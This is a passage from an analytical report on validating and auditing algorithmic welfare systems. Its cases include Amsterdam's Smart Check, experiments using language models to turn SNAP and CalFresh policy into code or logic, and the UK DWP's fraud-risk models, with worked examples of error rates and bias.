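In the summer of 2023 the city used the corrected model on every new application. (Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, and the Algorithm Register from April to July.) The bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city also carried out more investigations, but the share that found something hardly improved. Officials concluded that the system was, in the Pulitzer Center's words, "still not fair and effective", and in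 November 2023 the city announced that it was shelving it.

The loss of accuracy is easier to explain than the new bias. When fewer applications deserve investigation, a smaller share of a model's flags are correct. Suppose a model flags six in seven of the applications that deserve investigation and a quarter of those that don't. If 500 of 1,000 applications deserve investigation, it makes about 554 flags, of which about 429 (77 per cent) are correct. If only 70 do, it makes about 292 flags, of which 60 (21 per cent) are correct. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but Lighthouse Reports found no such simple remedy for the reversed bias.

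Staff could read every curve in Smart Check, but they needed the results of live investigations to learn whether the people it flagged had done anything wrong. The city didn't try an opaque model, so the pilot doesn't show that one would have done better, and an opaque model would have made it even harder to work out what had happened. A readable score also didn't give anyone a legal ground for refusal. One official still had to confirm each flag, another investigated, and a third made the decision.

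The city's openness also had limits. To protect privacy, the city itself ran Lighthouse Reports' tests on the real data and returned only totals. It also could not reproduce all of its own earlier results. Its register entry, last updated in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claim that the model can select applications better than staff can.

### Eligibility law written as code

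Smart Check's inputs were readable, but they were patterns rather than legal rules. For the eligibility decision itself, an agency can write the law into the program. In an approach called rules as code, officials publish three versions of a rule: the legal text, a plain-language version of its logic, and code that a computer can run. People can then compare them.

For Dana's claim, each line of the code, from the pay conversion to the income limit, would carry a reference to the regulation it came from. Before launch, lawyers would work out the right answers for a set of invented households from the regulation, and programmers would check that the code gave the same answers. This would very probably have exposed the weekly-pay error, which a test against the agency's specification missed.

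American agencies are some way from this. Their policy manuals can run to more than a thousand pages, and outside vendors often turn these into software. As of March 2025, no US government agency published its eligibility code as open source, according to Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*. One state official described updating the old systems after a policy change as "a scramble".

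Code that applies the law is only as accurate as the legal interpretation it is based on. Citing a regulation beside Robodebt's averaging formula would not have made the formula lawful, but a lawyer asked to supply the citation might have noticed that no regulation authorised it.

Some legal terms are also hard to code. California's food-aid programme, CalFresh, counts only income that a household "reasonably anticipates" receiving. If a waitress earned $900, $1,400 and $700 in the past three months, code can calculate the average as $1,000, but the rule has no formula for deciding whether she can reasonably expect that much. A programmer could make the code always count the average, which would make decisions consistent but would replace the law's test with the programmer's own. It would be better for the code to stop until an official enters a figure and the reason for it. Australia's test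 of whether disability support is "reasonable and necessary" would need so many of these stops that the code would do little more than organise the paperwork.

### Language models as translators of policy

Turning a thousand-page manual into code takes a lot of expensive labour, so agencies would like language models to do it. Researchers at Georgetown University's Beeck Center and Massive Data Institute tried this with SNAP and Medicaid rules in 2024 and early 2025, mainly using OpenAI's GPT-4o.

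In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a template with blanks for items such as the income limit for each household size, and asked it to fill in the values for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. Without documents, it got none of the income or asset limits right, but it did much better on rules that are the same across the country. When the researchers also supplied relevant passages from the state manuals, it filled in nearly everything correctly. One mistake, about how long an approval lasts in Georgia, arose because the passage it needed was missing from the collection and the model answered anyway.

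A template helps because someone has already decided what the rules are about. When the researchers gave the model the manual and asked for Georgia's SNAP eligibility criteria in a more open-ended way, one of its answers began with an "age range of 53-59 years". The model had apparently found a passage about work requirements for older adults and presented the age range as a general requirement for food aid. Across 19 questions about Georgia's SNAP rules, its answers averaged 4.26 out of 5 for accuracy but 1.74 for completeness.

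The researchers then asked the model for a working program to decide who in Georgia must register for work as a condition of SNAP. They gave it a policy extract that contained everything it needed. With a short prompt, the model wrote a program that relied on an applicant's school status but never collected it, so the program crashed. A long, detailed prompt produced the best program, but even that was only partly correct.

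A step-by-step method, which the researchers had expected to do better, accumulated errors. The model summarised the policy, turned the summary into an outline of the logic, and turned the outline into code. The summary left out exemptions for people in their fifties who were unfit for work or caring for a small child. The outline then exempted every carer, without checking whom they cared for. The final program didn't run.

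An agency will at least notice when a program crashes, but one that runs smoothly and exempts the wrong carers could go unnoticed for years. The 2024 models are now old, and current ones may do far better at the same tasks, so Digital Government Hub's scores are a poor guide to what an agency would get today. But the researchers lacked a set of test cases written by policy experts, and an agency would need one however good its model was.

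### A CalFresh notice put to the test

The system that Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla built for CalFresh also uses a language model for translation, but it uses logic for the final check. The agency still decides who gets food aid, and the system tests whether the reason in the agency's notice fits the law, which is close to the comparison a judge makes.

First, software breaks California's food-aid regulations into separate provisions and builds a fixed vocabulary from them, with terms such as "gross income" and "household size". OpenAI's o1 model then turns each provision into a logical statement in that vocabulary, and the system stores the statement with its regulation number. The model does the same for the reason given in the notice. The facts of the case come from the record of an appeal hearing. Finally, a program called a solver checks whether all these statements can be true together.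 If they can't, it reports a contradiction and lists the provisions involved.

The worked example is a real case from 2020. San Diego County told a man who lived alone that it was ending his CalFresh benefits because his gross income was above the limit for one person. He worked 14 hours a week at the retailer Target for $12 an hour, and received $900 in unemployment benefit every two weeks. The county converted both amounts to monthly figures:

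14 × $12 × 2 = $336 every two weeks, and $336 × 2.167 = $728.11 a month

$900 × 2.167 = $1,950.30 a month

$728.11 + $1,950.30 = $2,678.41

Under the regulation, a household with income above the limit, $2,082 in this example, is ineligible. The notice gives excess income as the reason, and the facts put him above the limit, so the solver found no contradiction. When Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla changed the outcome from "terminated" to "eligible" but kept the reason, the solver reported a contradiction and correctly identified the provision, section 63-409.111.

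The hearing record shows that this check leaves a lot out. The man didn't dispute the arithmetic, but he said someone had told him that his unemployment benefit would not count as income. A different provision settles that, and the worked example doesn't test it because it takes his total income of $2,678.41 as given. The record also gives two limits for a person living alone: the ordinary $1,354, which the county applied, and $2,082 for people who qualify under a more generous category. His income was above both. The choice of limit would decide the case for someone with $1,700 a month, yet the formal rule makes the limit depend on household size alone.

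The solver would also pass Dana's refusal. If the agency's file puts her income at $3,683 and the notice says it is over $2,000, the reason is consistent with the rule, but the solver has no payslip to compare with the file. It would pass a notice with no figures too, although judges such as Winmill in Idaho have demanded more than that.

### What the CalFresh results measure

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla ran the system on 50 cases, ten for each of five kinds of eligibility rule. They tested each case once with its real outcome and once with the outcome reversed, for a total of 100 tests. They report an overall accuracy of 0.977, although the accuracies for the five categories average 0.98. They also scored how well the solver identified the provision at fault.

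| Type of rule | Accuracy | Score for finding the right provision |
|---|---|---|
| Student status | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Income | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Residency | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Citizenship | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Resources | 1.00 | 0.72 |

The last column gives an F1 score, which rises when the solver lists the right provision and falls when it lists wrong ones. If the solver names three provisions and only one is right, the F1 score is 0.5. The score for income is about 0.5, so a caseworker might have to read several provisions to find the one that matters.

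The accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because every failing case came from reversing the outcome. The solver had to detect that "your income is too high" is a bad reason for approving someone. Agencies rarely send letters like that. Real notices go wrong by using the wrong figure, applying the wrong limit or leaving out an exemption, and the experiment didn't include a set of notices with known faults of these kinds. So it can't show how many real notices are defective, or how many defects the system would catch. The paper's abstract claims that the method reveals legal violations in explanations that look reasonable to human readers, but the researchers had created the violations in the test.

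The translation into logic needs checking too. One of the published rules concerns students, who must meet at least one exemption to qualify for CalFresh. The model wrote this as "if the applicant is a student, then the applicant has an exemption", which implies that every student has one. If the agency correctly refused a student with no exemption, a solver using this rule would find a contradiction in a lawful decision. The correct rule is that a student without an exemption is not eligible. Student status was the only category with accuracy below 1.00, though that may be a coincidence.

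A lawyer who reads the rule can see this mistake and correct it once for every future case, which nobody can do with a mistake inside a language model. The system also does not rely on a chain of thought that may leave out what mattered, because it tests only the stated reason. A fairer trial would give the solver some notices that hearing judges had overturned and some they had upheld, and count how many of each it flagged.

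### Probabilities in place of fixed rules

Leonelli's Glassbox proposal also separates reading from reasoning, but it uses probabilities where the CalFresh system uses strict logic. Experts first draw up a Bayesian network, a diagram of the conditions that matter and how likely each one is given the others. A language model reads the claimant's documents and suggests a value for each condition. If the suggested values fit together badly, Glassbox uses the network to have the model recheck a particular point.

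In Leonelli's hypothetical example, the model finds that an applicant is unemployed but has unclear signs of regular income. The network flags the conflict, and the model rereads the bank statements and employer's references. The final record gives a 91 per cent probability that the applicant is unemployed, 83 per cent that he has no regular income, 97 per cent that he is resident and 88 per cent that he has paid enough contributions. The resulting probability that he is eligible is 87 per cent.

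An applicant could use this record to see which condition to dispute. It also shows how uncertain the facts are, whereas the CalFresh solver has to treat doubtful facts as settled. But if the law requires all four conditions, 87 per cent is too high, because the chance that the applicant meets them all can't exceed the chance that he meets the least certain one, which is 83 per cent. The network must therefore give some chance of eligibility to people who fail a condition. The figures are only illustrative, but they show how a probability model can relax a statute's requirements without making it obvious. An agency also has to pay or refuse, so someone would have to decide whether 87 per cent is enough.

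Leonelli wants the network to treat the model's readings as evidence of limited strength, so that a confident misreading does less damage. Suppose 20 per cent of unemployed applicants have regular income, which is odds of 1 to 4. If the model's reading of an applicant's bank statement triples those odds, they become 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent. The network still gives a higher probability to the applicant having no regular income. That is useful if the model misread the statement. If the model read it correctly, the network has discounted a document about this applicant because of what is usual for other people, which is the objection to a risk score.

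Glassbox is a research proposal, not a working system. Leonelli acknowledges that nobody has a reliable way to turn a language model's output into the kind of evidence the network needs, or a rule for when the system should stop asking questions. He also warns that a badly designed network would produce tidy records of wrong decisions, and that officials might trust them more because they look rigorous. For benefits, it seems more promising to use probabilities for uncertain facts, such as whether two documents refer to the same job, and fixed rules for applying the law once someone has established those facts.

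### Flags that point to one discrepancy

An agency could make reasons easier to check without writing all its law as logic by using a tool that flags individual discrepancies, like the one in Chohlas-Wood's simulation of SNAP payment errors, published in November 2026. A reviewer can check such a flag more quickly than a bare risk score.

The simulation covered 27 states (counting Washington, D.C.) whose error rates in the public data were at least 6 per cent, the level at which states must start paying part of the cost of benefits. In it, reviewers corrected errors before any money went out. Risk scores alone brought 25 of the 27 below the threshold, flags alone brought 19, and the two together brought 26. The sevenfold difference in cost between scores alone and the combination is the median for the 25 states where both approaches brought the error rate below 6 per cent.

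Nobody has shown that a real tool can match the simulated one. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the tool would flag 80 per cent of the errors visible in a file and that 80 per cent of its flags would be right. He also assumed that a reviewer would need five minutes per flag and correct 80 per cent of the genuine errors. He assumed that an ordinary check of one part of a file, such as earned income, would take ten minutes and have a 50 per cent chance of correcting what was wrong.

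Much of the advantage follows directly from these numbers. In an hour, a reviewer can check 12 flags, of which 9.6 are genuine on average, and she corrects about 7.7. In the same hour she can make six ordinary checks, and she would correct only three errors even if every part she checked contained one.

The estimate of ten minutes per check seems to favor the flags. In a case study that Chohlas-Wood used as a benchmark, experienced staff checked both earned and unearned income in less than five minutes. He would count that as two checks taking 20 minutes. When he cut the time to five minutes per check, the flags' advantage fell from sevenfold to 3.5-fold. At the case study's pace, it might fall below twofold, although quick checks may also miss more.

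When he changed other assumptions one at a time, the cost ratios ranged from 2.5 to 14, and the combination was still cheaper in most places each time. But he never varied only the share of flags that are right. If just 20 per cent were right, the reviewer would correct about two errors an hour instead of eight, and claimants would receive many pointless requests for documents.

Any tool of this kind would miss some errors. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the tool could not detect income from a job the claimant never mentioned, because such a job leaves no trace in the file. That is why flags alone were enough in California but not in Massachusetts, where the simulated reviewers ran out of visible errors before the state reached the threshold. The costs do not include building the tool or connecting it to existing systems.

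He suggests testing real tools on case files in which independent reviewers have already found the errors, then timing staff as they work through the tools' flags. The files should include refusals, because his data came from households receiving SNAP and so could not show mistakes that kept a family out of the programme. A tool that compares payslips with calculations might well detect that the agency had treated Dana's two weeks of pay as one week's, but only if the agency ran it on claims it was about to refuse.

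## What can be validated when the model cannot be explained?

Chohlas-Wood's proposed trial needs case files whose errors independent reviewers have already found. An agency with such files can also test a model nobody can explain, because it only has to compare the model's outputs with the right answers. The agency can learn how often the model is wrong, in which direction and for whom, but not why the model picked out Dana's claim.

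### Finding the right answers

The correct answers used to check a model have to come from people who work without it. The agency picks claims at random, including ones the model didn't flag, and experienced staff decide each one again from the documents and the law. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does something like this every year to estimate how much it overpays. For 2024–25 it drew about 12,900 claims, or 0.05 per cent of the total, and asked the claimants for evidence such as tenancy agreements and bank details, according to *Fraud and error in the benefit system, Financial Year Ending (FYE) 2025*.

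Staff also need to agree on what makes a claim wrong. The following year's edition of DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* counts a claim as fraud or claimant error only if the person did not meet the conditions for some or all of the money and the review stopped or reduced the payment. A late form that made no difference to the payment would not count.

A small sample is enough to estimate an overall error rate. If 200 of 2,000 randomly chosen claims are wrong, the rate among all claims is probably between 8.7 and 11.3 per cent. But a group that makes up a fifth of claimants would have only about 400 claims in that sample. If 40 of those were wrong, the group's rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 13 per cent. An agency that wants to compare groups should draw extra claims from the smaller ones. It also needs a separate sample of refused claims, because a sample of people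 who receive money can't include anyone who, like Dana, was refused.

### A model three times better than chance

Suppose an agency has 100,000 claims and has learned from random checks that 10 per cent are wrong in both group A (80,000 claims) and group B (20,000 claims). It then uses a model that flags 5,000 claims, and reviewers find that 1,500 of them are wrong. Checking 5,000 claims at random would have found about 500. The agency can truthfully announce that its model is three times as good as random selection at finding wrong claims.

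| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Correct claims | 72,000 | 18,000 |
| Claims flagged | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Flagged claims that were wrong | 1,200 | 300 |
| Flagged claims that were correct | 1,800 | 1,700 |
| Share of flags that found an error | 40% | 15% |
| Share of wrong claims that the model caught | 15% | 15% |
| Share of correct claims that the model flagged | 2.5% | 9.4% |

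Among people whose claims are correct, those in group B are nearly four times as likely to be flagged as those in group A. Group B files a fifth of the claims but makes up almost half of those wrongly flagged. The agency gains little from this, because the model catches the same share of errors in both groups, and a flagged claim in group B is only one and a half times as likely to contain an error as one picked at random. Different starting rates could explain part of the gap between groups in Amsterdam, but they can't explain the gap here because the starting rates are equal.

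The model also misses 8,500 of the 10,000 wrong claims, which the agency would never learn if it checked only the flagged ones.

Suppose Dana belongs to group B and the model flags her claim. The table shows that 85 per cent of the flags in her group are mistaken, so she has a good argument that hers means little. But she can't tell from the table whether the model reacted to her changes of address, her irregular hours or something in her employer's letter. A model could produce exactly these figures because it penalises poor English, which might well be unlawful discrimination, or because it handles two-week payslips badly, which a developer could fix. To find out which, someone would have to alter the files and run them again, as Lighthouse Reports did with Rotterdam's model.

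### Running the new system beside the old one

An agency can run software in parallel with its caseworkers before letting it affect anyone. The caseworkers decide claims as usual, while the software processes the same claims and nobody acts on its results. Suppose the two disagree on 400 of 10,000 claims, and independent reviewers find that the software was right in 250 of those cases and the caseworkers in 150.

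The software and the caseworkers can agree on a wrong result, so checking only their disagreements misses some of the errors. If reviewers also check 500 of the 9,600 agreed claims and find 10 wrong, the software and the caseworkers probably share about 190 errors across all the agreed claims. Adding these to the errors already found would bring the software's total to about 340 and the caseworkers' to about 440. The software would still make fewer errors, but more than half of them would be on claims where it agreed with the caseworkers.

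Even a careful parallel run can't show how staff will behave once they see the output, or whether new applicants will resemble earlier ones. Amsterdam's corrected model looked fair on old applications but showed the opposite bias in live use. Random checks therefore have to continue after launch. If the invented model's flags rise from 5,000 to 7,000 a year but it still finds only 1,500 errors, the share of useful flags drops from 30 to 21 per cent. An agency that reports only the number of errors found will miss this drop. The agency should also run a fixed set of claims whose correct outcomes are known through every new version before using it.

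### Appeals as a warning

An agency can collect appeal results at no extra cost, but they are a poor measure of how often it is wrong. Suppose two offices each refuse 1,000 claims, 200 of them wrongly. A charity near the first office helps people appeal, so 100 do and 60 win. At the second office, 10 people appeal and 6 win. Appeals succeed 60 per cent of the time at both offices, although only 20 per cent of refusals were wrong. Counting successful appeals would make the first office look ten times worse than the second, even though their error rates are the same.

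Appeals are good for identifying particular faults. If 30 of the 60 successful appeals involved two-week payslips, someone should check the line of code that converts them. This works only if the agency records why each appeal succeeded and compares the records across offices. It also requires a decision that people can appeal. If a model flags a claimant for review and staff later clear her, she has nothing to appeal, so the appeal figures don't include her case, however much trouble the review caused her.

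### The UK's model for advance payments

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on low incomes. People who need money before their first payment can ask for an advance. A machine-learning model scores these requests for fraud risk, and an official decides on the high-scoring ones before any money goes out. In October 2025 this was the only machine-learning model the Department for Work and Pensions had deployed, with four more in development and testing, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025).

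DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering April 2024 to March 2025, describes a sensible way of checking the model's results. Officials receive the model's referrals mixed with requests from a control group. They see no score and don't know which requests the model flagged, so they can't refuse one just because it was flagged. The control group includes some requests the model rated low-risk, which gives DWP a chance to find fraud the model missed.

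According to the assessment, the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraudulent requests as a random sample containing high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the sample were high-risk and half low-risk, with no adjustment, the model could do at most twice as well as the sample, because even if every fraudulent request were in the high-risk half, that half's fraud rate would be only double the rate for the whole sample. DWP probably means that it took the same percentage of each kind, or that it weighted the results, but it should state which.

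DWP's definition of "fraudulent" is a bigger problem, because it counts a referral as correct if an official refused the payment. If an official turns down a woman who has just left her husband because she can't produce a tenancy agreement, her case would count as a success for the model unless someone independent reviewed it. Hiding the score from officials reduces the risk that they copy the model's mistakes, but it can't reveal mistakes they would have made anyway.

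The assessment compares how likely the model was to refer requests from different groups and how likely those referrals were to be correct in this sense. A figure of 1 means no difference from the comparison group.

| Group | Comparison group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
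| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

(For people aged 66 and over, the model's referral rate was 49 times that of the comparison group, but they made up only 0.1 per cent of the data.)

DWP considers it a good sign when a group's two figures are both above 1 or both below 1. The model does well by that test on young people and badly on people aged 55 to 65. It referred people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often, but those referrals were correct little more than half as often. This pattern is similar to group B's in the invented example.

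The test is too lenient in judging how well the model works for couples. DWP calls the result for couples good because both figures are below 1. But the model referred couples nearly as often as single people, and if 40 per cent of referrals of single people were correct, only about 10 per cent of referrals of couples were. A model that worked well for couples would have referred far fewer of them.

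Referrals of requests from non-UK nationals were about as likely to be correct as those from UK nationals. But the model referred non-UK nationals' requests at more than twice the rate, so more than twice the share of their requests were referred and then approved by an official. DWP points out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so some of the fraudulent requests in this group may not have come from foreign nationals. That could explain why the model refers the group so often, but honest foreign claimants still face the extra checks. DWP also says that nationality is not a protected characteristic under the Equality Act, which is hard to defend because the Act defines race to include nationality.

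The assessment gives only ratios, not the rates behind them. If 3 per cent of the random sample was fraudulent, then about 9 per cent of the model's referrals were, and officials approved the other 91 per cent. If 20 per cent of the sample was fraudulent, then more than half of the referrals were. Nobody outside DWP can use the ratios to work out what share of honest claimants the model flags, which is the figure that showed the difference between groups most clearly in the invented example.

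Age is the only characteristic in the assessment that DWP regards as protected. The assessment leaves out other protected characteristics, including race, sex and disability, because too few of the people the model referred had answered the optional equality questions. An independent auditor could collect the missing data by surveying a random sample of referred and unreferred claimants and following up those who didn't reply.

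A wrong referral usually does less harm here than it did in Rotterdam. When officials approved a referred request, the median delay was one day. Someone who is refused can ask again, and the refusal doesn't decide their main claim. But the median doesn't show how long the longest waits were, and people who ask for an advance often need it for food or rent. DWP concluded that there was minimal concern about discrimination, decided to retrain the model and kept it running in the meantime. DWP's figures here are no longer the latest. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending, has since published the department's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), which concerns a newer assessment of the model's effectiveness.

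### Targeted Case Reviews and the 21 per cent figure

DWP is now testing another model on people who already receive Universal Credit. The department set up Targeted Case Review in 2022 to find and correct wrong claims, according to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). Claimants have 14 days to send in evidence, which sometimes includes documents that are years old, and risk losing their benefit if they don't.

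In 2026 DWP disclosed that it was testing a machine-learning model to help choose which claims to review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that staff will still make every decision and that some of the model's criteria must stay confidential. Dame Sarah Healey, DWP's most senior official, said the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected.

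The same IBTimes UK article says that only 21 per cent of reviews find payment errors, a figure it credits to the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group. Because the article is about a new model, readers could easily mistake this for the model's accuracy. An earlier Polish Express article, *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*, also credits the Lab but applies the figure to the whole review programme, which re-examines more than a million awards a year. The National Audit Office gives almost the same figure, 20 per cent of claims reviewed in 2024–25, and says this was below what DWP had expected.

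Jed Meers of the Lab also co-wrote an academic study of the reviews, *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026). The study drew on interviews with 22 claimants, far too few to produce a national percentage, so the 21 per cent probably comes from DWP's own data. Whatever its source, the figure describes the programme, not the model being trialled. It does show how many people go through a review that finds no error, about 790,000 a year if there are a million reviews.

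The 21 per cent could serve as a benchmark for the model, but a comparison with random selection would be better. In 2023 the MP Jonathan Djanogly asked officials why they were paying for the review project when it found errors in 30 per cent of claims, the same as random sampling, Tech Monitor reported. An official replied that AI could achieve a higher hit rate. Djanogly's question is still the right one to ask about the current trial. DWP's published overpayment rate for Universal Credit, 9.7 per cent in 2024–25, can't be used to answer it because that is a share of money, while the 21 per cent is a share of reviews, in which a £5 mistake counts the same as a £5,000 one.

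The Department for Work and Pensions could test the model by choosing 5,000 claims to review with it, 5,000 by the existing method and 5,000 at random, without telling staff how each claim was chosen. It could then publish how many errors each set contained, how much money was involved, and how many people in each group were reviewed without an error being found, all without revealing the model's criteria.

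### The case for keeping a model secret

An agency can have good reason to keep a model's criteria secret. Suppose a fraud model gives high risk scores to claims that use a newly opened bank account. If this became known, a gang filing 500 invented claims could open its accounts a few months earlier. The agency would lose a useful warning sign, and honest claimants would gain very little. A private supplier may also argue that disclosure would let competitors copy a design it had spent years developing.

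Cofone and Strandburg distrust both arguments when an agency makes them on its own behalf. They set out four conditions for harmful gaming. The criterion must be only a rough proxy for what the agency wants to know, people must be able to change it, they must be able to do so easily, and the change must make them look more eligible without making them so. The age of a bank account probably meets all four. Declared income mostly doesn't if the agency checks it against employers' records, because a claimant would have to deceive her employer too, or actually earn less.

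They find the trade-secret argument particularly weak in government. If an agency commissions a system, the contract already pays for inventing it, and if the agency builds the system itself, it has no competitors. DWP says no third party was involved in its advances model, so it can rely only on the gaming argument.

Cofone and Strandburg also treat age as something people can't change to game a system. That is true of real claimants but not of invented ones, whose age a fraudster can choose, so DWP has the stronger argument on this point. But its own conduct weakens its case. It carried out a fairness analysis of the advances model in February 2024 and later released it with the details about age and nationality blacked out. Officials said this was to stop people from gaming the system, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. In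 July 2025, DWP published new results for age and nationality. It is hard to see why such results would no longer help fraudsters if they would have before.

### Using error patterns to decide who sees more

Under Cofone and Strandburg's proposal, the gap between 2.5 and 9.4 per cent in the invented example would require the agency to explain itself. If it couldn't, it would have to disclose more, in stages and to particular audiences.

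The direction of the errors matters as well as their number. Cofone and Strandburg argue that refusing food aid to a family that needs it almost certainly harms society more than paying a family that doesn't. A food-aid system that makes mistakes should therefore err mostly towards paying. If it errs mostly towards refusing, somebody should ask whether the agency is more concerned about the embarrassment of overpayments than about families going hungry. Cofone and Strandburg accept that a rough model may be good enough for initial screening before a proper review. But an agency has a weak case for protecting such a model as a valuable secret, since it contains little worth copying.

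The agency usually counts its own errors. If it treats every refusal as correct, as DWP's assessment does, the table leaves out cases where an official makes the same mistake as the model and wrongly refuses a claim, so those cases don't trigger further disclosure. The scheme needs someone outside the agency who can check the count.

An agency can give an outsider access to information about a model without revealing it to fraudsters. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, asked whether the advances model used nationality or ethnic origin. IMA (2026) reports that DWP shared classified information, including during a visit, and that this assured the IMA that nationality "or similar, is not a risk factor in the model".

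The IMA's access to the model is a real improvement on simply trusting DWP, but it only answers questions about the model's inputs. The referral rate of 2.27 for non-UK nationals is an output, and a model can produce it without using nationality as an input, because other information about a claim can stand in for nationality. The public also has to take the IMA's word for its findings, since it can't publish what it saw. An overseer with this kind of access could at least publish the error rates for each group, which would reveal nothing about the criteria.

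### What public registers reveal

Governments increasingly list their algorithms in public registers. The UK's entry for the advances model, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, appeared in December 2025, although DWP had been using machine learning on requests for advances since 2021. The entry names the team responsible and states that an official reviews each referral and that claimants can appeal decisions in the usual way.

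In seventeen of the entry's fields, DWP states only that it has withheld the information under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers law enforcement. There are good reasons to hide the model's design, but DWP also withheld its account of whether the training data was complete and representative, and it is much harder to see how a fraudster could use that. It also withheld how many requests the model scores, which Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* puts at almost a million a year. In the field for risks and how they are reduced, DWP repeats its view that there are minimal concerns and names no risk.

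Many systems have no entry in the register. It held 125 records in March 2026, up from 33 a year earlier, and 11 of the 125 mentioned fraud, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* (2026). The ministry in charge admitted to the Public Accounts Committee that some expected records were missing. So a system's absence from the register doesn't show that the government isn't using it.

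The Dutch city that uses the Avola rule engine has a fuller register, which lists 18 systems in use and 2 retired ones and labels each as high or low risk. Avola's entry describes its data, the laws it applies, the caseworker's role and how to complain. But when de Troya and colleagues asked city staff, ombudsmen and campaigners to map how the city controls the system, the group identified dangers that nobody could have found from the register alone. These included wrongful refusals, a gradual decline in the system's performance and claimants' inability to contest wrong decisions.

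Reviewers can use a method from aviation and industrial safety to look for missing feedback as well as broken parts. For example, complaints may reach a caseworker but not whoever maintains the rules. Somebody also has to follow a real case through the controls to see whether they connect, because a register only lists them.

Registers are still worth having. De Troya and colleagues cite research which found that filling one in makes organisations take stock of their systems and the risks. They also cite critics who want registers written for ombudsmen and watchdogs rather than the general public. That seems right for benefits, because Dana is unlikely to read an entry about data processing before she appeals, but her adviser might, and an ombudsman with a hundred similar complaints should.

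### Who should audit, and with what access

Much of what the public knows about DWP's models came from outside pressure. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the 2024 analysis through a freedom-of-information request. Its *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that the Public Accounts Committee found DWP had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", and that DWP then promised to publish its analysis of bias. Charities and committees can get documents this way, but they usually can't see case files.

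An auditor needs to be independent of both the agency and the supplier, and to have a legal right to the records. In Britain the National Audit Office would be a natural choice, with help from the data protection regulator. Statisticians can design the sample, but people who know benefits law have to decide what each claimant was owed. The auditor should draw the sample itself, because an agency that picks the files can leave out those that would embarrass it. The auditor needs to see unflagged and refused claims as well as flagged ones, and a log of every change to the system. It should also be able to run altered claims through the version of the system that was in use on the date of a disputed decision. It should publish the error rates it finds, even if it can't publish all its evidence.

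An auditor checking a rule engine's results should also read its rules. Checking results would have exposed the weekly-pay error, but might have required recalculating a few hundred claims, while a lawyer reading the code with a programmer could have found it in an afternoon.

### When to stop a system

An agency should decide before launch which results would make it stop using a model. Once the model is running, staff have reorganised their work around it and managers have promised savings, so the agency will have reasons to retrain it and carry on. DWP says it retrains the advances model after "a significant reduction in performance" or if a fairness assessment finds disparities, but doesn't say how large a reduction is significant, or what would make it switch the model off.

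The invented agency might have decided to stop using its model if flags in any group were less than twice as good as random picks, or if honest people in one group were more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in another. The model would have failed both tests, despite being three times as good as chance overall. Where to set the limits is a political choice, and it makes sense to set stricter ones for a system that can hold back someone's food money than for one that causes a day's delay. Exempting only group B would not solve the problem, because the agency would then be using group membership to decide whom to investigate. It would have to go back to random checks until it found the cause.

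Other reasons for stopping don't depend on any error rate. If lawyers advise that a method has no legal basis, as they did with Robodebt, the agency should stop using it that day. It should do the same if it has ended its random checks or lost track of which version made which decisions, because it can no longer tell whether the system works.

Switching a system off protects only future claimants. If the agency corrects the weekly-pay error in June, Dana's March refusal still stands, and so do those of everyone else who was wrongly refused after sending in a two-week payslip. Someone has to find those claims, recalculate them and pay the arrears without waiting for each person to appeal.

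## What do claimants and the public trust, and does explanation change it?

Suppose the agency discovers in June that it wrongly refused Dana aid, and pays her what it owes. In July it writes to tell her that it is cutting her aid by $40 a month. She can check the figures, phone someone, appeal or take the agency's word. If the agency is wrong, taking its word will cost her $480 a year.

Officials often hope that explaining decisions will restore people's trust. That would be good for Dana only if the agency's decisions deserve it.

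### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, commonly defined as the willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions because you expect them to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor them. *Exploring the roles of trust and social group preference*, a study of vaccine allocation, uses this definition. Trustworthiness means deserving that attitude. A trustworthy benefits agency gets most claims right and corrects the ones it gets wrong.

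Trust is well placed when it rises and falls with performance. Suppose one agency wrongly refuses 2 in 100 eligible applicants and another wrongly refuses 20 in 100, but the public gives both a trust rating of 5 out of 7. If better letters raise both ratings to 6, people will trust both agencies more, but their trust still won't reflect the difference in error rates. In most experiments on this subject, participants give their views on an invented decision. These experiments can show what raises trust, but usually not whether that trust is well placed.

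### Faster decisions and more wrongful refusals

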